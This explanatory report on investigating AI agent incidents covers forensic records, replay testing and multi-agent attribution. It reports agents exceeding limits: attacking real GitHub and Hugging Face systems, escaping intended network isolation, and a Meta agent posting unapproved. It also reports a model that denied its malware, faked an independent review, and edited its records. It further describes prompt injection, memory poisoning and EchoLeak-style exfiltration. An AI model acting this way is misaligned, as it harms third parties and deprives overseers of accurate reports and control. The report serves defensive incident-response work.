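The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, traced a similar alert much more directly in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

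The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and quickly found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub. AISI declared an incident, and within an hour of the alert it had ended all the test runs and isolated the machines involved.

Unlike ROME's developers, AISI knew that the machine hosted an agent whose task was to attack a network. AISI had deliberately given the agent open internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against misuse. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes AISI's technical report as saying that the access was part of the configuration and "not due to sandbox escape". An attack by the agent was therefore an obvious possibility, though its choice of real targets was a surprise. ROME's developers were running tasks in sandboxes that they expected to limit network access, so hostile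 traffic to an outside address suggested to them that the sandbox was broken or that someone else was responsible.

The published accounts don't allow a comparison of speed, because ROME's developers give no times. AISI's hour is also counted from the alert, which came three days after the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI says general security monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that monitoring built to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. The alert came from the agent's use of Tor to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. The responders discovered the most serious action, the malicious code, only when they looked at what else the agent had done.

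AISI therefore had to search well beyond the run that set off the alert. Over the following hours and days, it reviewed all 122 runs, using automated transcript scanning and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of these runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used what it had left. A later agent's trajectory would show it picking up an existing account, but a responder would have to look in an earlier run to learn where the account came from.

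AISI also found that in a number of runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents went outside the limits even with the correct instructions.

### From the firewall to the trajectory

Both teams relied on several kinds of record, which differ in what they contain and in how far a responder can trust them.

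| Record | What it contains | What usually writes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results | The harness, partly from text that the model produces | The reasoning may be missing, shortened or wrong |
| Harness log | The start, end and outcome of each tool call | The harness | It lists the command but not everything the command set off |
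| Host records | Programs started, files changed, and which program started which | The operating system or security software | An agent or intruder with administrator rights may alter them |
| Network records | The time, source, destination and volume of traffic | Firewalls and other equipment outside the machine | Encryption hides the content, and several agents may share an address |
| Identity records | Logins and the use of keys and tokens | The login service | They identify the credential but not who was using it |

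On the build server from the earlier sections, a responder could work backwards from the night-time connection. The firewall's record gives the time, the source machine and the network port. Host records identify the program that opened that port and the chain of programs that started it. If the chain leads back to a shell that the harness launched, the harness log should contain the matching tool call. The trajectory then gives the text the agent had received before it made the call. Identity records can also show whether the same credential was in use on another machine at the same moment, which would suggest that somebody had stolen it.

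The host records matter most because they show the chain of programs from the harness to the connection, even when the clocks disagree. Without them, the responder has to match alerts to commands by time, and a firewall clock that runs 90 seconds fast is enough to produce a wrong match. The chain can also expose a compromised package, since the program that opened the connection will have started during the installation without appearing in the agent's command.

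Host records are also easy to lose. Many operators run each task in a temporary sandbox, then delete the sandbox and any records in it. Network and identity records normally survive, but they may not distinguish between agents. If 50 agents share a service account and an outgoing address, the responder can tell that one of them was responsible, but not which one.

### What an agent leaves on disk

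In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined in detail the traces left by OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's machine. OpenClaw takes instructions through messaging services such as Telegram and WhatsApp, and can run commands, send email and control a browser.

The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it might store data. They then carried out a series of known actions on a virtual machine running Debian Linux, from installing OpenClaw to making ordinary requests, and saved a copy of the disk after each one. They compared each copy with the one before to list the files that the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out the system's background activity, inspected the remaining changes and checked them against the actions they had taken.

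The session transcript was the richest source. It contained the user's messages, the available reasoning, and the tool calls and their results. Each tool call had an identifier linking it to its result, and a shell command could also have a duration and an exit code, which indicates whether it succeeded. Other files held the agent's current and earlier settings, long-term notes, scheduled tasks and the outcome of each run. Separate runtime logs recorded when tools started and stopped. A tool call that appears in those logs but not in the transcript suggests that someone tampered with the transcript.

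Responders may have only a short time to make that comparison. When its logging system starts up, OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old. A responder who restarts the agent on the third day, perhaps to see whether the problem recurs, may therefore destroy the first day's logs. Deleted transcripts last longer because OpenClaw renames the file instead of erasing it.

Transcript labels can also mislead. OpenClaw can create a subagent, a temporary helper for part of a task, and the main agent's instructions may appear in the subagent's transcript as user messages. Someone reading only that transcript could conclude that a person had asked for the action. Gruber and Hilgert show how to link the subagent's session to the session that created it.

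Once the investigator has a timeline, they propose placing each action on a scale:

- directly instructed by the user
- derived by interpretation from an ambiguous instruction
- autonomously initiated by the agent
- indeterminate

If the build server's operator asked the agent to repair a test, downloading a missing component would probably belong in the second category, while opening a tunnel that the repair did not need would belong in the third. If the transcript were lost and only the firewall record remained, the action would be indeterminate.

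The scale measures how far an action lies from the user's request and has no category for an adversary. If an agent follows an instruction hidden in a web page, the user didn't ask for the action, but calling it "autonomously initiated" would hide the attacker's role. A responder therefore has to determine separately what prompted the action. Gruber and Hilgert recommend tracing each significant action back to a user message, a stored memory, a scheduled trigger or the agent's earlier reasoning. Web pages and tool outputs belong on that list too.

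The study also covers only one version of one program on one operating system, and it leaves out network traffic and the machine's working memory. It tests representative actions under controlled conditions, whereas a responder at a real incident doesn't know in advance what the agent did. Even under those conditions, the same request didn't always leave the same traces. A request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes changed a file of periodic tasks. Settings and directory layouts stayed the same between runs, but the agent's reasoning, choice of tools and notes varied.

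OpenClaw doesn't store the exact text the model received at each step, and its notes and settings may have changed since the incident. An investigator can therefore often only approximate the information the agent had.

Other agents may leave far less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compare their results with an earlier forensic study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for running several agents together. The investigators in that study recovered no reasoning and no structured record of tool calls, partly because AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging.

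### The agent's own account

An agent's transcript often contains an explanation for its behaviour, such as "I opened the tunnel to reach the test service". Responders can use host and network records to check whether the agent opened the tunnel, but no outside record can directly confirm why it did.

The AISI incident shows how unreliable an agent's statements can be. When someone warned publicly that the agent's code contained malware, it replied, "Nothing in my PR [pull request, a proposed code change] downloads or executes anything," according to the technical report's timeline as Willison reproduces it. The agent then used a second account to post a supporting review and thanked that account for its independent verification. A summary of the model's reasoning includes a plan to delay the review so that it would look independent. AISI adds that the agent edited its earlier activity to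 make it appear harmless.

Here the reasoning was much more revealing than the public statements, but it was unreliable in another way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up study of the same incident, reports that the model wrongly described the real people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. A responder who took that at face value would have concluded that the agent had not attacked any real people.

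The model often had poor reasons for this belief. When the investigators later asked it whether the project's maintainer was real, it frequently cited a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent as bait left by the test's designers, although a human developer who uses that agent would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument from the tested models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They interpret the pattern as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it carry on with the task, though they call their evidence about the cause relatively indirect.

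Mythos 5's answers to direct questions afterwards were a poor guide to what it had done or would do. When asked separately, it often said that the attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack when the investigators let it resume a simulated version of the task.

Mistakes of this kind can also spread through the record. During a long task, the harness periodically replaces the agent's earlier history with a summary so that the text fits within the model's context limit. In this case the summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and real systems, and the agent then worked from that description. A responder who reads only the summary will repeat the mistake, and needs the original messages and tool results to correct it.

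Sometimes the full reasoning isn't available. Gruber and Hilgert note that OpenClaw stores only what the model provider chooses to return, which for several leading models is a summary. They also cite research showing that models' reasoning often leaves out cues that influenced their answers. So if a planted instruction doesn't appear in the agent's reasoning, that is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

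The agent's reasoning is still useful. Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it, though they acknowledge that it comes from the model under investigation and that it is unclear how to verify it. Responders can best use it as a source of leads. If it mentions a second account, for example, they can ask for that account's login records.

Tool calls and results are more reliable than the agent's reasoning if the harness records them and the agent can't change them afterwards, but often it can. For example, OpenClaw keeps its transcripts in the user's home directory, and an agent that runs commands as that user can normally edit them unless the operator confines its commands to a container. The runtime logs are on the same machine, so an agent or intruder that can alter the transcript may be able to alter the logs to match, which makes agreement between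 them much weaker evidence that the transcript is accurate.

An operator can reduce this problem by having the harness send each entry immediately to a separate machine, using a credential that the agent can't reach. Numbering the entries makes gaps visible. These steps protect the record from later changes, but if the agent writes a false explanation, the separate machine will preserve it. If an intruder controls the harness, the entries may be false before the harness sends them, so the responder has to rely on records from the firewall and the login service instead.

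## Telling a malfunctioning agent from a hijacked one

Once the records link an alert to the agent's tool calls, the responder still has to find out whether an adversary caused them. Machine and network records seldom help, because a hijacked agent uses the same harness, account and tools as one acting on its own, and the only difference is where the instruction came from.

The model doesn't reliably keep track of that origin either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, notes that agents often process web content, tool outputs, memory entries and the user's instructions in one shared context. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) uses the term "source role" for whether a passage counts as an instruction or data. A user who asks for a summary of an email has authorised the summary, but not any instructions in the email. The source role depends on what the user requested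 and how the text arrived, so a responder can often establish it from the records even if the model misclassified the text.

### Four routes and their traces

Prompt injection usually leaves the best trace, because the planted text has to be in something the agent read. If the harness stored every tool result in full, the text is still in the trajectory. If it stored only links, the responder has to fetch the pages again, and the adversary may have changed them since. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 23 experts on what reports about compromised agents should contain. The paper warns that manipulated context may exist only briefly, and recommends storing the full context where nobody can alter it.

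Investigators can start with what the agent read just before its behaviour changed. *AgentSentry* (2026), which proposes a defence against prompt injection, describes a test in which a calendar entry contained planted instructions to forward the user's unread email to an outsider, delete the sent message and then carry on with the scheduling task. In most of the benchmark's attack runs, the planted instructions could affect the agent's first step after reading them.

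An agent's citations don't reliably show which text influenced its actions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which describes a separate defence with a similar name, warns that agents sometimes follow an instruction they have read but attribute the resulting value to the user's prompt. A responder therefore has to check everything the agent retrieved, including material it didn't cite.

An adversary may poison an agent's memory months before the agent acts on it. Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions or search a store of company documents, and a false entry can affect every later run that retrieves it. Cai, Kim and Liu (2026), in *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents*, point out that the poisoning and the harm usually occur in separate runs. If the adversary edits the store directly, only the later run appears in the agent's records. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the EU's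 AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for six months, and that this period may end before anyone recognises a gradual compromise.

An adversary can also alter a tool description, the text the model reads to learn what a tool does and how to use it. The harness normally supplies this text before the agent starts work, so it may not appear among the tool results a responder reads. If the adversary later restores the original wording, the responder needs an earlier copy or a checksum to detect the change.

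A thief who uses the agent's API key from another machine is an outside intruder. The agent isn't involved, and the activity has no matching tool call. But a thief who gets into the account the operator uses to assign tasks can give the agent a new one. The trajectory then looks normal, with a user message followed by the requested work. To discover the theft, the responder has to check the login records or ask the operator whether they sent the message.

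| Route | Where the instruction enters | Trace it may leave | Why the trace may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A web page, email, file or tool result | The text in the trajectory | The harness kept only a link or a summary |
| Poisoned memory | Saved notes or a document store | The stored entry and the record of its retrieval | The log of who added it has expired |
| Altered tool description | Text that the harness gives the model at the start | A difference from an earlier version | Nobody kept the earlier version |
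| Stolen credentials | The operator's own channel for assigning tasks | An unfamiliar login | The thief used the operator's machine |

### When poisoned memory looks like a faulty model

Cai and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that researches questions and writes reports, produced one report with incorrect information while its others were fine. The analyst considered three explanations: the model had made something up, someone had manipulated the web pages it used, or someone had poisoned its knowledge base. Cai and colleagues say the analyst could rule out the first two from the log. That seems optimistic, since the log listed links to the pages and a manipulated page can have an ordinary address.

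The log also didn't show which of what could be hundreds of documents was the poisoned one. To identify it, the analyst needed to find the function call that brought the false content into the program, and the log narrowed the candidates only to 1,518. Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, for this search, and report that an analyst using it found the right call in all eight incidents they studied. Origin is for programs whose source code fixes the order of the steps, so it doesn't cover agents that choose their own next step, like the one on the build server. An operator of such an agent would do better to have the harness record which document each retrieval returned.

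In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested how an automated investigator handles this kind of attack. They set up three agents that wrote business reports together, and planted fake company policy documents in the agents' shared memory. The agents then included customer identifiers that the real policy prohibited. The researchers gave 64 confirmed failures to an existing attribution method, and it blamed the model in all 64. An operator who accepted that answer would retrain the model, leave the fake document in place and see the violation return.

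Human responders could do better than this result suggests. The attribution method came from research into which agent causes a failure and at which step, so it may have been unable to name a stored document as the cause. In 59 of 65 cases, the agents' reasoning cited the planted document as authority for what they did, and a responder reading the transcripts would have seen that.

Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that a misaligned agent, one with harmful tendencies of its own, could produce identical session logs even with clean memory. That matters only if the logs omit what the agent retrieved, because otherwise the responder can compare the retrieved document with the policies the company really issued.

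The threat also exists outside laboratories. Ahad and colleagues cite work by Microsoft's Defender team, which identified 31 companies in 14 industries that were poisoning the memory of AI assistants.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how little of a hijacking the victim might see. Copilot is an assistant that can draw on a company's email and documents. The flaw's public record, CVE-2025-32711, describes "AI command injection" that allowed an unauthorised attacker to disclose information over a network (GCVE, 2025).

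*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies four conditions for the attack: the attacker could send an email, Copilot could access the organisation's content, it followed instructions in retrieved text, and it could send a request outside. In a controlled demonstration, the Aim Security researchers who discovered the flaw got Copilot to retrieve other data and put it into a request that an attacker could observe, without the employee having to do anything.

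Most of this would look normal to a responder. Companies receive email from strangers all day, and Copilot is supposed to read company documents. As Heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* explains, access controls limited Copilot to data the employee could reach, but this could include sensitive material. A responder who checked permissions would therefore have found nothing wrong.

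According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers didn't need to do anything further. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also entered "none" for exploitation in the public record, three days after publication.

Customers would have had difficulty checking whether anyone had used EchoLeak. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The service itself sent the outgoing request, so the user's browser and the company's endpoint records might not have shown it. Copilot is also a hosted service, so its customers probably faced the same difficulty. Confidence that nobody used EchoLeak therefore depends mainly on Microsoft, which was in the best position to know but also had an interest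 in the answer.

### When failure and attack combine

In a case like EchoLeak, an adversary wrote the planted email, but the assistant also failed. The email would have been harmless if Copilot had treated it purely as data or had no way to send requests outside. Many hijackings will involve both an attack and an internal failure, because planted text only works if an agent follows it and has the permissions to carry it out.

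Suppose the operator tells the agent on the build server to follow the setup instructions in a repository, and an adversary has added an instruction to send out the server's access tokens. The operator meant only the ordinary setup steps, but the agent treats the added instruction as part of its task and sends out a token with far wider permissions than a test repair needs. The company would probably have lost much less if any one of three things had been absent: the planted instruction, the operator's loose wording or the token's broad permissions.

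As with other combined causes, the responder has to record both the attack and the bad configuration. If the team records only the attack, it will block one repository and leave the agent ready to follow malicious instructions in the next one. Recording only the bad configuration may mean that nobody ever looks for what the adversary did with the token.

### Meta's incident in March 2026

An incident at Meta had no apparent adversary and fits neither label well. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* describes the incident from internal communications and an incident report. A software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that another employee had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval.

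According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the employee who had asked the question followed the advice, and some engineers gained access to systems they should not have been able to see. The exposure lasted about two hours. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident but denied that mishandling had harmed any user data. Engadget adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified contributing issues, and that a source knew of no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

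No one instructed the agent to make the unapproved post. But a person opened up the access after reading advice that turned out to be wrong, as employees sometimes do with advice from a colleague or a web page. The incident is probably best described as an uninstructed action followed by a human mistake, with other faults that outsiders can't assess.

Public databases emphasize different parts of the same incident. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) refers to a "rogue AI agent" that acted without approval. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* says more clearly that an employee reportedly followed the agent's advice. A responder who had only the OECD summary might search the agent's tool calls for a change to access settings. The login records would more likely identify the employee, and the responder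 would have to ask them why they made the change.

### Replaying the run

When a responder finds suspicious text in what the agent read, the most direct test is to rerun the task without that text and see whether the agent still takes the same action. Judging whether the action looks like a sensible part of the task is less reliable, because an adversary can make a planted instruction look relevant. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives this as the reason for testing what caused an action rather than whether the action seems plausible.

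1. Return to the point just before the agent read the suspect text, and restore the same model, settings and earlier context.
2. Replace the real tools with stand-ins that return the recorded results, so that the replay can't repeat the harm.
3. Run the task 20 times with the suspect text in place.
4. Run it another 20 times with harmless text of a similar kind instead.
5. Compare how often the agent attempts the action.

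Suppose the agent attempts the action in 17 of 20 runs with the text and 2 of 20 without it. The rates, 85% and 10%, differ by 75 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference typically varies by chance, is √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 20 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 20), or about 10 points. The difference is roughly seven standard errors, so the text is the likely cause.

The text may not have caused the action in all 17 runs. Assuming the text never prevents the action, about 10 of the 85 percentage points would have occurred without it. The probability that the text was necessary in the original incident is then (0.85 − 0.10) ÷ 0.85, or about 88%.

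Now suppose the counts are 12 and 9. The difference is 15 points and the standard error is about 16, so these runs don't show whether the text had an effect. If the true rates were 60% and 45%, the team would need about 87 runs of each kind to expect a difference of two standard errors.

Researchers have built several versions of this test. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) removes one segment of the context at a time and measures how much each one supports the agent's proposed action. In a successful injection, an untrusted segment has more influence than the user's request. *AgentSentry* runs a masked replay after each tool result to find where the takeover began. Both defend a running agent, but a responder could use the same comparisons afterwards.

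*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step of a failed run and then re-executes everything after it. It counts a step as responsible if any one of several replacements leads to success. This test is useful for finding a repair but lenient for assigning blame. If an agent would succeed in 10% of fresh attempts regardless of which step was changed, five replacements give a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of at least one success. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead measures how the whole distribution of outcomes shifts. This is closer to what a responder needs, but Shah validated the method only on synthetic cases.

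Ahad and colleagues report that their counterfactual test identified the responsible memory entry with 87.5% accuracy and no false alarms, while a method that examined only the entries' content found none of the responsible entries. This is encouraging, but they tested it on attacks they had built themselves.

### From a causal text to an adversary

A positive replay shows that the text influenced the agent, but not that an adversary wrote it. If the agent downloads a component after reading an error message that it is missing, removing the message will probably stop the download too. *AttriGuard* distinguishes content that supplies evidence and details for the user's task from content that drives an action beyond what the task warrants. The neutral version in a replay should therefore keep the ordinary information and remove only the suspected instruction.

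An instruction that an agent followed may not have come from an attacker. In the AI Security Institute's incident, one agent left messages that later agents found and used. A replay without those messages might well have changed what the later agents did, even though no outside adversary had planted them. The responder still has to find out who wrote the text and why it was there.

Finding no planted instruction is weaker evidence against hijacking if the search was likely to miss one. In the earlier example, the odds were six to one for malfunction over hijacking. Suppose a search followed by a replay identifies a planted instruction in 70% of hijackings and wrongly identifies one in 2% of malfunctions. These numbers are invented. If the responder finds such an instruction, the odds become 6 × 0.02 to 0.70, and the probability of hijacking rises from 14% to about 85%. If the responder finds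 nothing, the probability falls to about 5%. But if the harness kept so few records that the search would identify a planted instruction in only 30% of hijackings, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 11%.

Nobody knows how often an agent whose actions look like an attack has been hijacked rather than malfunctioned. Pustozerova and colleagues note that researchers have published extensively on attacks against AI systems, but that relatively few operational incidents are on record.

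### What weakens a replay

Because a model's output is partly random, investigators can learn very little from replaying an incident once with the suspected injected text and once without it. If the agent attempts the action half the time regardless of the text, about one in four such pairs of runs will show the action only when the text is present.

The agent's environment may have changed since the incident. A website may return a different page, or another engineer may have fixed the failing test. Recorded tool results solve this only while the replayed agent takes the same actions as the original. If it opens a page the original never opened, the team has no recorded result and has to invent one or use the live page.

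Model updates may be a more serious problem. If the provider has replaced the model, the team is testing a different agent, and a model can change even when its name doesn't. An operator that hosts its own model can keep the exact version, but a customer of a closed service may have no way to get the earlier version back.

A planted instruction can also remain after its source is deleted, because the agent may have repeated it in its reasoning, a saved note or a summary of earlier work. If the responder removes only the original web page before replaying the run, the agent may still act on the copy, making it look as though the page had no effect. Kim and colleagues deal with a similar problem by masking the agent's earlier reasoning. In an investigation, it is safer to start the replay from a point before the agent read the instruction.

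If a responder hasn't found the planted text and removes the wrong passage, the agent takes the action just as often, which looks like a malfunction. The same thing happens if an adversary planted the instruction in two places and either copy is enough to cause the action. The responder removes one, sees no change, puts it back, removes the other and again sees no change. Both results are accurate, but it would be wrong to conclude from them that neither passage mattered.

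### When several agents could each have caused the harm

The problem of two sufficient texts also arises with agents. Under the ordinary test of causation, an agent caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose that agents A and B take jobs from the same queue, and A uploads a file of customer data to an outside service. If A had been switched off, B would have taken the job and uploaded the file. Removing either agent alone would not have prevented the harm, so neither counts as a cause under this test.

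Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a way of investigating such cases. They worry about "attribution laundering", in which a harmful act is spread over interchangeable agents until no single one appears necessary. HANSARD is a design for a complete system of records and analysis. It starts with the effect of removing an agent X, which is the same comparison as in a replay:

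v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm if X is removed)

When the investigator removes A, the other agents can react, so B can take over A's job. Sardianos and colleagues therefore add a second measurement, in which the investigator keeps some events as they were in the original run. If B did nothing in that run, the investigator keeps B idle and then removes A. The harm disappears, which identifies A as a cause. B is not a cause, because it did not upload anything.

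They also calculate a "synergy residual", ρ, which compares the effect of removing all the agents with the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time:

ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v(each agent)) ÷ v(all agents)

A value near 1 means no single agent was decisive. A value of zero or below means removing single agents would have been enough. The table uses invented numbers to compare the shared queue with a sequence in which A copies the file to a shared folder and B uploads it from there.

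| Measure | Interchangeable agents | Agents in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with both agents running | 100% | 100% |
| Harm without A | 95% | 5% |
| Harm without B | 95% | 5% |
| Harm without either | 5% | 5% |
| v(A) and v(B) | 0.05 each | 0.95 each |
| v(both) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| ρ | 0.89 | −1 |
| Shapley share | 0.475 each | 0.475 each |

The last row shows how HANSARD divides responsibility. A Shapley share is an agent's average contribution over every order in which the agents can join the group. In the first column, A's share is the average of 0.05 (its effect alone) and 0.90 (what it adds to B). In the second, it is the average of 0.95 and 0. The shares are the same in both columns although the cases are quite different, so an investigator also needs ρ to tell them apart.

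The shares can also mislead if read as blame. In the shared queue, B receives half of the responsibility for an upload it never made, because B would have made the upload in A's absence. That helps an engineer decide what to fix, but it seems a poor basis for saying who did what. Sardianos and colleagues report causes, responsibility and accountability separately, which helps. They also acknowledge a study with human subjects in which no formal measure consistently matched people's judgments.

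HANSARD also counts an effect only if the lower end of its 95% interval exceeds a threshold that the investigator declares with the finding. In the earlier replay, the interval for 17 against 2 runs from about 55 to 95 percentage points, which would pass a threshold of 30. The interval for 12 against 9 runs from about −16 to 46 and would fail. Failing to find a cause doesn't exonerate anyone, because the investigator can test only a limited number of combinations.

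Sardianos and colleagues report no experiments. They describe HANSARD as an architecture rather than a system, and say the largest gap is the question of when a replay is valid. They haven't calibrated ρ or studied how it behaves when agents are partly interchangeable and partly in sequence. Operators often run spare agents for reliability, which would produce a high ρ even if no one were hiding anything. The overhead of recording and replaying everything is also unknown.

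Their grading of evidence could be useful sooner because it doesn't depend on ρ. The lowest tier, E0, is a story pieced together from an ordinary log, and it supports only hypotheses. E1 requires a sealed record with proof that nobody has changed it or left out entries from the channels it covers, which is enough to describe events and recommend repairs. A claim of causation needs E2, which adds replays with stated intervals. Naming a responsible person or organisation needs E3, where independent records from separate organisations agree.

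The ROME team's published diagnosis would probably count as E0, since its report mentions neither sealed logs nor replays. An operator can't reach a higher tier unless it set up the necessary records before the incident. In the first hour, most responders will have to act on E0 evidence, whatever standard the final report has to meet.

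## When the victim and the agent's operator are different organisations

In the build server example, one company owns both the alert and the agent, so its responders can read the trajectory. If the agent attacks another company, each company has only part of the evidence. The victim can see the hostile commands, the addresses they came from and the stolen credentials, but not which model chose the commands, what task it was working on or which account it ran under. The operator has the task and the trajectory, but its staff may see only one odd run among thousands, with no sign of the damage elsewhere.

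*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the observability gap. Chocron and colleagues point out that the vendor, the company that hosts the model, may hold the missing evidence. The vendor logs each call to the model and the account that made it, but can't see what the agent then does with the output. Human attackers also hide their identity, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge, but with an agent even the operator may not know that an attack has happened.

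Which of the four candidate causes applies also depends on whose system is under investigation. If company A's agent breaks into company B without instructions, A can correctly call the incident an internal failure while B correctly calls it an external compromise. B's label suggests an adversary, although perhaps nobody at A wanted the break-in.

### What each company knew, day by day

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which host models and datasets uploaded by AI developers. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the open internet, but they reached it through a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages.

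There are three first-hand accounts. Hugging Face published a disclosure on 16 July and a technical timeline on 27 July. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the third, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on the same day. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

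| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | No reported suspicion | Traced a port scan on its research network to an evaluation, and let the run continue |
| 5–7 July | No reported suspicion | Found an administrator-level break-in on its package server, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | No reported suspicion | No reported suspicion that agents had internet access again |
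| 11–13 July | Had an intruder in its production systems, and detected it around the end of this period | No reported knowledge of the attack |
| 16 July | Knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not which model or whose | Had not connected its tests with the attack |
| 17 July | Heard from OpenAI, which got in touch as a customer | Thought that its own data at Hugging Face might be affected |
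| 19 July | Had still not identified the operator | Investigated a break-in on its own network and saw no link |
| 20 July | Recognised credentials, a server name and an outside account from OpenAI's investigation | Concluded that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | Said it believed OpenAI had no malicious intent | Publicly named its own models |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) correctly attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system and noted that the harness appeared to come from security research. It mentioned two possibilities for the model: a hosted model whose safeguards the attacker had bypassed, or an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) without restrictions. The model mainly responsible was instead an unreleased research model in its developer's own test. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played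 a smaller part. Hugging Face had the evidence to recognise an agent, but the disclosure did not mention the possibility that the agent belonged to a company that did not know about the attack.

OpenAI had useful evidence much earlier. According to OpenAI, its responders investigated the port scan on 27 June and found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package server to pass messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had brought the server down, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a break-in. They rebuilt the server, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had grasped that the agents were communicating or why it mattered.

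Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That seems fair, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered a faster response. But the responders in June correctly traced the scan to an evaluation, and this may have reassured them, since the agent is supposed to hack in such a test. Their response was close to closing an alert as "just the agent", except that they had traced the scan first.

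OpenAI connected its own agents to the Hugging Face attack after an alert about different activity. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, monitoring software flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the Hugging Face compromise, which had ended six days earlier. If the agents had done nothing conspicuous that day, OpenAI might have kept believing for much longer that it was just a worried customer.

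The responders preserved files from an account the agents had used on an outside storage service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also said that the storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's package server had appeared in its investigation.

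OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face first noticed that hostname. If it was before 20 July, Hugging Face had evidence pointing to OpenAI but didn't know how to interpret it. The hostname alone would not have shown whether OpenAI's own agent was responsible, because an outsider who had broken into OpenAI and was sending traffic through its server could have left the same trace.

OpenAI's report says the two companies first spoke on 17 July, while Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists their first contact under 16 July. Either way, the victim and the operator were in touch for at least three days before realising they were investigating the same incident.

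Most of the evidence for when OpenAI learned what comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's investigation process and had not seen its report before publication, so their account can't confirm those dates.

### Why the accounts begin on different days

The accounts give different start dates because they count from different events. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), covers about 108 hours, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. It begins with the earliest action Hugging Face could recover. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reprints the timeline's summary.

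OpenAI's timeline starts on 8 July, when an agent reached an outside website shortly after midnight UTC. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. Wijk and colleagues start their timeline with the evaluation runs launched from 7 July, and also date the attack on Hugging Face itself to 11 July. So the two accounts, both based on OpenAI's records, agree that the attack reached production on 11 July, and Hugging Face's earlier date covers preparations on other people's machines.

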